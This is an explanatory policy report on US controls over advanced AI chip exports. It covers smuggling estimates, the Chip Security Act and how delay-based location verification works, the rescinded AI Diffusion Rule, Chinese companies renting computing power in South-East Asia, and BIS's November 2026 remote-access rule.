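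Nvidia also argues that smuggled servers are often useful only for a short time because they get no official support or software updates, Jacobs reports. Counting a smuggled H100 as a full H100-equivalent may therefore overstate its value to a Chinese developer, especially if the server breaks down and nobody can supply parts.

Governments in the region admit that they cannot track the chips. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the US wanted his country to monitor every Nvidia shipment (Fortune (2025)). Later that year Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship such chips. In November 2026 the minister's successor was still asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, which seems inconsistent with the permit rule.

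US officials have made allegations about individual cases, but the public estimates of the total number of smuggled chips come from outside the government. SemiAnalysis claims that the Commerce Department has privately reached a figure similar to SemiAnalysis's own. If so, publishing the department's method would help outside researchers, who have to guess the detection rate from studies of tax evasion.

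## The Chip Security Act and location checks

CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. Regular checks would replace guesses about how many chips are smuggled, and would show which exporters and middlemen had handled the missing ones. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passing Congress in December 2026, would require exporters to use such a check or an approved substitute.

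### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. A week later, U.S. Congress records show, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced a House version with the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster and six others. Cotton's text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had three main parts:

- Every advanced chip would need a way to verify its location before export.
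- Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had suffered tampering.
- The Commerce Department would study further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to alter how an illegally acquired chip works.

Later versions of the bill were weaker. A July 2025 draft already let exporters use audits or certifications instead of location signals (U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), compares the original bill with the text that a House committee approved in March 2026. In June 2026, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

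| Duty | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security check on exported chips | Within 180 days, by location verification | Within one year, by any of several methods | Within one year, by any of several methods |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
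| Use of those mechanisms, if Commerce judges them appropriate | Required within two more years | Commerce may require it | Commerce may require it |

The June text allows four kinds of check. The first is a periodic audit or inventory where the chips are supposed to be. The second is a periodic attestation that all the chips are accounted for, which can come from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation Commerce considers reliable. The third is a "ping", a signal that the chip answers over a network. The fourth is any other method Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

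The law's effect would therefore depend on which methods Commerce chooses, and these could differ by region and company. If Commerce accepted attestations from companies it believed to be reliable, the law would add little to the promises exporters collect now. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest company might have time to move its servers.

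The requirements also would not apply to chips inside the United States. In Operation Gatekeeper, buyers allegedly claimed that some chips were for American customers and then exported them secretly. Such chips would carry a location check only if Nvidia put the same software on everything it sold.

### Votes and status in December 2026

The bill has had little open opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. But Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the full House then passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill, without comparable chip provisions. Reports disagree about the Senate's version. Kasanmascheff describes chip restrictions in a proposed Senate amendment, while The Korea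 Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act.

The scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed then gave the bill's supporters a chance to advance it. In November the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the final NDAA (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The negotiators then needed only the agreement of Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

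The negotiators therefore agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. On 4 December they had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little in the last negotiations, but the final wording could still differ from the June text. For example, the Reuters explainer in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a duty to notify the government of suspected diversion, which the June text left to Commerce.

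If the law were signed in December 2026, a one-year deadline would require location checks by December 2027, about six months later than the original deadline. At Epoch AI's median estimate of the 2025 smuggling rate, smugglers would bring about 240,000 H100-equivalents into China in those six months, though location checks would have stopped only some of them.

### How a chip can prove where it is

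The ping in the bill relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Researchers call the method delay-based location verification. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes it with the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
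2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends back the result. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and the number is new each time, so nobody can use an old reply.
3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be at most.

The last step is a short calculation:

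maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Any reply within 20 milliseconds would also rule out mainland China.

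A cautious regulator could assume that part of the route was not fibre and use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes China. But the longest acceptable reply would fall from 20 milliseconds to about 13.

Replies take longer than the distance alone requires, because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 3 milliseconds to go there and back. If detours and signing added 7 milliseconds, the total of 10 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which is still enough to rule out China.

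The extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, this limits attackers, because interfering with the signal adds delay and so widens the area where the chip might be. A chip in China that took 25 milliseconds to answer would fail the test, and slowing its reply further would not help it pass. Satellite positioning lacks this advantage, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes it as easier to falsify, although it is much more precise.

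The method works less well near China. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so to show that it was outside China, a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city within about 1.5 milliseconds. Signing the response could alone take longer than that. Inspectors would probably have to visit such places unless the chips could sign faster.

### What the method needs

Location checks depend most on keeping the chip's secret key from being copied. If someone copied it, another device could answer in the chip's place, and the calculation would give that device's location. The key therefore has to stay inside tamper-resistant hardware, and the software that uses it needs protection too. Recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, which is why supporters think the method needs only new software.

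Location checks also need at least one landmark server in each region with many chips, run by someone the checkers trust. A server in Singapore can confirm the location of a chip in Malaysia but not one in Brazil, because a reply from Brazil would take far too long to pass the check.

The checks also have to be regular, because a reply shows only where a chip was at that moment. With weekly checks, a company could move a chip just after one check, but the next would show that it was gone. Someone must also keep a list of the chips to be checked. IAPS suggests a central registry, and the June text would allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

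A missing reply does not prove smuggling, because the chip could be broken, switched off or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If 1 million chips were due to answer each week and 1 per cent failed to do so for innocent reasons, they would add 10,000 alerts a week to BIS's backlog. The June text partly addresses this by giving owners a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone has to report a failure. For offline data centres, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to on-site audits as the alternative.

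### Comparison with other checks

Officials currently rely mainly on what exporters and buyers declare and on visits to a few sites. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers inspections by video.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared location | Where the owner says the chip is | The owner can lie |
| Physical inspection | Which chips were in a building that day | Visits are expensive and rare |
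| Video inspection | What the camera shows an inspector | The owner can stage or fake the video |
| Delay-based check | That a particular chip is within a certain distance | The chip must be installed and connected |

These methods work better together. IAPS proposes that officials use delay-based checks on all the chips and save video or site inspections for anomalies. This would be a better use of BIS's 11 overseas officers than sending them to count servers whose location could be checked remotely.

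The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have passed a delay-based check, because a dummy has no working chip to sign a reply. Thousands of servers would have failed to respond, perhaps within weeks of delivery and long before Commerce's inspection. The buyer could still have claimed that the servers were in storage, since IAPS notes that delay-based checks reveal little about chips in transit or in warehouses. To prevent this excuse, a rule would have to set a deadline for each new chip's first response.

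Location checks would also have helped with Megaspeed by showing which of its chips were still outside China, but they could not have shown who was using those chips. A chip in Malaysia passes every location check even if a Chinese company is renting it, which is why the remote-access rule of November 2026 requires other evidence.

Investigators would learn from the location checks that a chip was missing and who had last owned it, but the checks would not stop a smuggled chip from working. Exporters could then refuse to sell that customer any more chips. This could deter a company that wants a steady supply, but it would do less to stop a shell company that plans to make one large purchase and disappear. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista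 que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

### Nvidia's software and the question of feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had already launched Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, optional software for customers who want to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

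Foster says Nvidia's representatives were more forthcoming in private. He says that when he discussed the technical requirements with them, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.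 That is fewer than Megaspeed's group alone reportedly imported, but far more than a laboratory experiment would involve.

A tool that helps an honest customer manage its chips may still fail against a dishonest one. If the software passes on a location that the customer can change, it is little better than the customer's own word. Cheating is much harder if an outside server measures how long a signed reply takes to arrive. Nvidia's programme is also voluntary, so the company decides which customers it covers and can end it when political pressure eases. A law would bind AMD and other chipmakers as well.

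Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the delay-based method on Nvidia's H100s, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also cites one. This weakens the claim that the method is infeasible, but a demonstration cannot measure how often honest customers would fail the check once hundreds of thousands of chips were using it. A public trial in several countries, with published error rates, would be better evidence of that than private assurances from Nvidia.

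### Objections to the bill

Cost is probably the weakest objection to the ping itself. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of three eight-chip servers. In September 2026 CSET found that pings were also the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's account of an MIT Technology Review report.

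*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects that BIS would also need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. CBO puts the cost of the bill's mandate on private companies below $214 million a year, but this covers only giving information to Commerce. The figure excludes what chipmakers would spend to build and run the security mechanisms because, for legal reasons, CBO does not count conditions for an export licence as mandates.

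Nvidia's main public objection is about security, and its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is reasonable in general, because attackers could exploit a flaw in any new software on a chip, and a remote off switch would be an obvious target. But a location check does not need to be able to disable the chip or read the customer's data, since the server gets only the chip's identity and its response time.

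*The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, goes too far when it says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require changes to hardware or a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a block on use outside a permitted area). But the text does not forbid Nvidia to build a kill switch, and it leaves Commerce's other legal powers intact. A foreign customer who reads about Foster's next bill could reasonably see location checks as a first step towards remote control.

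The chip bills could cost American companies sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that customers will turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

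The satellite case is a reason for caution about broad controls but a weaker argument against location checks. Huawei grew in China before any such requirement, while American restrictions and Beijing's own policy were both keeping Nvidia out. Huawei also cannot meet demand at home, so a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil would struggle to get enough of its chips. This could change as Chinese production grows, but the June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

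Location checks might increase exports. In both the original bill and the June text, Congress asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls on chips that have security mechanisms. If weekly checks show that a chip in Thailand is still outside China, the United States has less reason to restrict sales to Thailand for fear of smuggling. But Congress would only be asking for recommendations, and foreign buyers would have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would get anything in return.

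Chinese suspicion is a separate problem, because the Act would also cover chips that the United States licenses for sale to China. Beijing had already questioned Nvidia in July 2025 over an alleged back door in the H20. A mandatory American location check would give Beijing another reason to keep Nvidia's chips out, even if the software revealed nothing about what they were computing. That would be a setback for those who want China to depend on American technology, but opponents of the H200 sales would welcome it, at least until Huawei can replace Nvidia's chips.

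## The AI Diffusion Rule and chips rented abroad

Before January 2025, BIS mainly controlled whether advanced chips went to China, a few dozen other countries or Chinese-owned companies. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which also tried to limit how much computing power most other countries could build up. BIS never enforced the rule and took eighteen months to replace it after dropping it. During that time, Chinese companies rented more and more computing power in South-East Asia.

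### How the rule worked

BIS required a licence to send an advanced chip to any country, with exceptions for sales it considered safe. It made the requirement this wide partly because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. Its earlier controls covered even small numbers of chips in countries of concern, but BIS now also wanted to limit clusters elsewhere that were large enough to train the most advanced models.

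The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally keep buying chips for use within that group without a licence. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, faced these limits:

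| Limit outside the allied group | Amount | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to one customer without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 |
| Default cap for one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP in total | About 50,000 |
| One approved local operator in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| One approved operator from the US or an ally | 7 per cent of its computing power in any one country and 25 per cent in all of them | Depends on its size |

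The allowance of 26.9 million TPP let ordinary businesses and universities buy chips without waiting for US government approval, but it would be little help in training a frontier model. The rule defined an advanced model as one trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so the roughly 1,700 H100s covered by the allowance would need nearly five years to reach that total.

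BIS excluded distributors from the allowance and required exporters to report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, which made it harder for a buyer to split a large order among many small companies.

The country cap was meant to stop operators that BIS had not approved from building a large cluster. But the cap of 50,000 H100s still allowed a training run of 10^26 operations, which one company could complete in about two months if it had all the chips. BIS was relying on the cap becoming small relative to the clusters of leading developers, which it expected to be many times larger by the end of the decade. A government could get its cap doubled by promising to protect the chips.

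Operators that wanted more had to apply for approved status and accept security conditions. BIS set the limits for local operators about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. An operator from the US or an ally could build in many countries under one approval, but American operators had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have placed at most 500,000 abroad, with no more than 250,000 outside the allied group and no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

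The last part of the rule covered model weights, because a thief who copied an American model would not need to train one. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. According to Mondaq, companies from the US and its allies could send such weights abroad without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. Open models were exempt. BIS also put no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface, since the weights then stay on the developer's servers.

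The rule also limited renting, but only at the largest scale. Buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not, without permission from BIS, rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. A Chinese company could still have rented enough to train a smaller model or run inference.

### Objections to the rule

Governments left off the list of allies had reason to resent it. They included Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, as well as Israel and Switzerland. India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same default cap as Iceland. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the rule as a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that controlled how many chips countries could import, where they could put them and how they had to secure them.

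Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says many other American technology companies had warned that it would disrupt and harm their business. Chip sellers would have lost some foreign orders, but the big American cloud companies could have gained an advantage over local rivals, because one approval would have let them build in many countries.

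Critics also feared that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. This objection was weak in the short run, because the caps for 120 countries added up to about 6 million H100s and Huawei had few chips to spare. It was stronger in the long run, because governments and companies plan data centres years ahead. A country that expected Washington to ration chips indefinitely would have reason to help a second supplier develop.

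The case for the rule rested on the claim, made in IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, that computing power limits every major AI company, both in training models and in serving users. If so, the United States could influence who built frontier AI by deciding where large clusters went. But BIS would have had to track chips in about 120 countries to restrict a much smaller number of buyers.

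### What the Trump administration did instead

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement but did not issue one until November 2026. National Law Review criticises the decision to drop a working rule before its replacement was ready.

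In the meantime BIS relied on guidance. Besides its warning about Huawei's chips, it published advice on spotting diversion and told exporters to take extra care with data centres of 10 megawatts or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. If an eight-chip server uses about 10 kilowatts, a data centre of that size could run up to 8,000 H200s. BIS singled out these sites because China could rent enough computing power from them to train AI models.

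A third document dealt directly with training models for Chinese companies. BIS (2025) warned that three activities might need a licence:

- sending advanced chips to a cloud company that will train models for a Chinese company;
- putting chips that a cloud company already has to that use;
- helping with such training as an American person or company.

However, the licence requirement applied only if the exporter, cloud company or American helper knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a commercial chatbot for ByteDance did not meet that condition. Even a careful supplier can rarely tell how people will use a general-purpose model once it is finished. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. The threat was probably a weak deterrent,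 since BIS hardly used the list over the following year.

The press release announced a warning about both training and inference, but the policy statement lists only training. A Chinese company renting chips to run an already trained model therefore faced even less risk.

The administration preferred to negotiate large chip sales with individual governments, beginning in the Gulf. President Trump visited the region the week BIS dropped the rule, and during the trip the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

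In 2024 the US government made G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, as a condition of keeping its access to Nvidia's chips and securing a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Officials feared that Chinese companies would get access to restricted hardware through third parties.

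The amounts authorised in 2025 were not obviously more generous than those the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. National Law Review gives the B300, the processor in these systems, a TPP of about 54,000. If each of the 35,000 chips counts as one B300, each company could buy about 1.89 billion TPP. That is more than twice the default cap for a country, but almost exactly the amount the rule would have allowed an approved local operator by early 2026.

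The two approaches differed mainly in how countries qualified. Any company outside the arms-embargoed countries could read the Diffusion Rule's conditions and apply. Under the Gulf approach, the US government could ask for whatever it wanted from each government, including investment in the United States, and adjust the number of chips as it learned more. This gives American negotiators more influence, but a country without such an agreement cannot tell what it would have to do to get one. An agreement with the Emirates also did not limit what a data centre in Malaysia could rent to ByteDance.

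### Why renting seemed lawful

Cloud companies relied on a BIS letter that long predates large language models. In 2008 a company asked whether export rules applied to cloud and "grid" computing, in which customers use other people's machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

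BIS also told the company that it need not ask about customers' nationality. If a customer sent the results of a computation to another country, the provider would not normally count as the exporter. There were exceptions for EAR-covered software or technical help that the provider sent to the customer, and for services that the provider knew would directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes.

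In 2014 another company asked about customers who use software on a remote server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning and concluded that nobody exports the software when a foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. According to DeButts (2014), this was BIS's third opinion on cloud services. It did not mention rented chips, but it confirmed the view that the law covers what crosses a border, not the remote use of a machine.

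Both letters covered when a cloud company exports something to its customer. Shipping chips to the cloud company is plainly an export, even if renting them out is not, but neither letter covered whether Nvidia or a server maker may ship chips to a cloud company that plans to rent them to a Chinese company.

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Most companies took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would own. On that reading, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could not buy B200s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed the restriction on ownership, saying that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered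 Entities* (2026) explains that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had made it unclear whether the requirement still applied to them.

In November 2026 BIS said that the phrase "for an entity" had covered some rentals all along. If so, some suppliers that had equipped data centres for Chinese customers since 2023 had broken the law. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about BIS's claim, and The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that US controls "did not bar" such rentals before the new rule.

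BIS's reading has some support in the Diffusion Rule, where BIS had described part of the 2023 controls as covering certain activities "on behalf of" Chinese companies, which could include running a data centre for one. But this reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2025 statement, in which it warned only about models for weapons and military intelligence. BIS had no reason to limit the warning to those uses if shipping chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese customers already needed a licence. A supplier that read the statement could reasonably have concluded that commercial rentals were allowed.

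### What Chinese companies rented

National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. This suggests that the rental business grew quickly, though the imports also include smuggled chips and chips for other customers.

According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre to process it, apparently without breaking any law. With eight chips in each server, they had about 2,400 chips.

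A similar case in Indonesia involved newer chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips owned by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat in Jakarta.

Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were also training their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia, according to two people cited in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They said such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" and said the arrangement was "all legally compliant". Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* adds that the companies leased the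 computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Neither report gives the number of chips involved.

The timing suggests that the H20 restriction pushed some training abroad. Chinese companies would have wanted to rent chips there anyway, because a company in Malaysia could rent them the H100s and B200s that Nvidia could not sell in China.

The largest reported deal came in March 2026. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to deploy 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The article also mentions "some 500" processors, which probably means 500 racks of 72 chips each. At 2.3 H100s per B200, the cluster would equal about 82,000 H100s, or about a fifth of what Huawei hoped to add in 2026 with its 950PR.

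Aolani said it was then running hardware worth about $100 million, so the plan would increase its equipment about 25-fold. It is unclear how many of the chips had arrived by November 2026. If the Diffusion Rule had been in force, this one cluster would have exceeded Malaysia's default cap by more than 60 per cent. Aolani would probably have had to apply for approved status and tell BIS about any business with Chinese government or military organisations.

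Moonshot AI's reported use of Nvidia chips in Thailand and Alibaba's reported prepayments to Megaspeed are less direct evidence of renting.

There is no good public count of the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, but Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of legally imported and domestically made chips by the end of 2025, smuggled and rented chips together came to slightly less than that. Subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents leaves roughly half a million rented. But the two estimates may not cover the same date or use the same definitions. Even if they do, the range for smuggling is so wide that the rented amount could be anything from almost nothing to about 900,000.

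### Is renting safer than selling?

The argument for letting Chinese customers rent chips abroad is that the chips' owner can cut off a customer's access, and the United States can press the owner to do so by threatening to stop the owner's supply of new chips.

Renting chips can also transfer much less computing power than selling them. If chips have a useful life of five years, a developer that rents 36,000 of them for a six-month training run gets a tenth of the computing power it would get by buying them, and other customers can use the rest. This advantage disappears if one company leases the whole cluster for most of its life.

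The provider can also monitor its customers, though not in detail. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see which applications its customers ran, and customers today have good reason to keep their code private. But a provider has to know how many chips it rents out and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most training a customer could do. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 300 servers in Kuala Lumpur would perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in three months if they contained H100s. The planned ByteDance cluster could reach 10^26 in about five weeks. A regulator could therefore identify the largest customers without reading their code.

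Cutting off a customer can be hard in practice. A small cloud company that has built a $2.5 billion cluster mainly for one client could go bankrupt if it lost that client, so it will not want to look for reasons to end the contract. The United States may have enough influence to force the company to end it, but only if American officials know who is using the chips.

The main argument against renting is that the customer can take the trained model home. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1 terabyte. It fits on an ordinary hard drive, and sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. The engineers who carried training data into Malaysia could have carried a finished model out in their luggage. Once the model is in China, the developer can run it on Huawei's chips, and the US government cannot recall it.

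BIS made this point in the Diffusion Rule, warning that someone who stole a model's weights could copy and send them anywhere in the world "instantaneously". The warning was about American models, but the same is true of a Chinese model trained on rented chips. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models openly, so anyone can download them, including the Chinese military.

Developers also save copies of a model at regular intervals during training. If a provider cut off a customer partway through a run, the customer would lose access to the chips but could keep the partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere.

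Whether renting is safer therefore depends on how the customer uses the chips. A company that uses rented chips for inference needs them every day, so losing them would immediately reduce the number of users it could serve. A cut-off works against training only if it comes early, so a government that learns about a cluster after the run has finished is too late. Suppliers are better placed to prevent this because they can ask who will use the chips before shipping them.

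## The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, companies that supply chips to data centres abroad have had to find out who will use them. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For AI, this mostly means Chinese companies.

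BIS wrote in the rule that it wants to make it harder for these companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's new label for AI.) But the threshold counts computing power regardless of how the customer uses it, so the rule also covers inference, which BIS left out of its May 2025 policy statement.

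BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. That fits with Treasury Secretary Bessent's public complaint two days earlier that Commerce had failed to blacklist Megaspeed.

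### How BIS counts the 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the equivalent as 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 B200s each. The servers for 758 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS told exporters in 2025 to take extra care.

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to work as one system by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The link can be purely digital. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta if it runs the two sites as one system.

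It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers together. The threshold applies to access for "companies", plural, and WilmerHale's account suggests that all Chinese customers of a data centre count towards one total. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would take a data centre over the limit. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. A combined total fits the wording better, but Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to calculate the total among the main issues for companies to raise in their comments.

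TPP measures how fast chips can work, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents them. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s for a week is far over the limit, while one that rents 750 for a year is under it, although it gets nearly eight times as much computing.

### What a supplier must find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, in the broad legal sense of "knowledge". BIS expects the supplier to collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to produce it on request. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

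These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS says this is to stop companies escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", National Law Review reports. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be expanding the idea of an ultimate parent to include control without ownership. This matters for a company like Megaspeed, which began as the offshore unit of a Chinese firm and now has a parent in Singapore.

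The supplier also has to consider its customer's customers. According to Holland & Knight, the rule applies if the data centre serves a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one, takes part in such training, or provides models to it. The last condition is very broad. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to sell servers to a data centre in Germany with two large tenants, each renting 400 H100s. One is the Munich office of a Chinese carmaker, and the other is a French start-up that sells its chatbot to hundreds of businesses, including a Chinese retailer. If BIS counts both tenants in full, the total is 800 H100s and the manufacturer needs a licence. The French company's 400 chips might count because of a single Chinese client, which the manufacturer would have to learn about from a company with which it has no contract.

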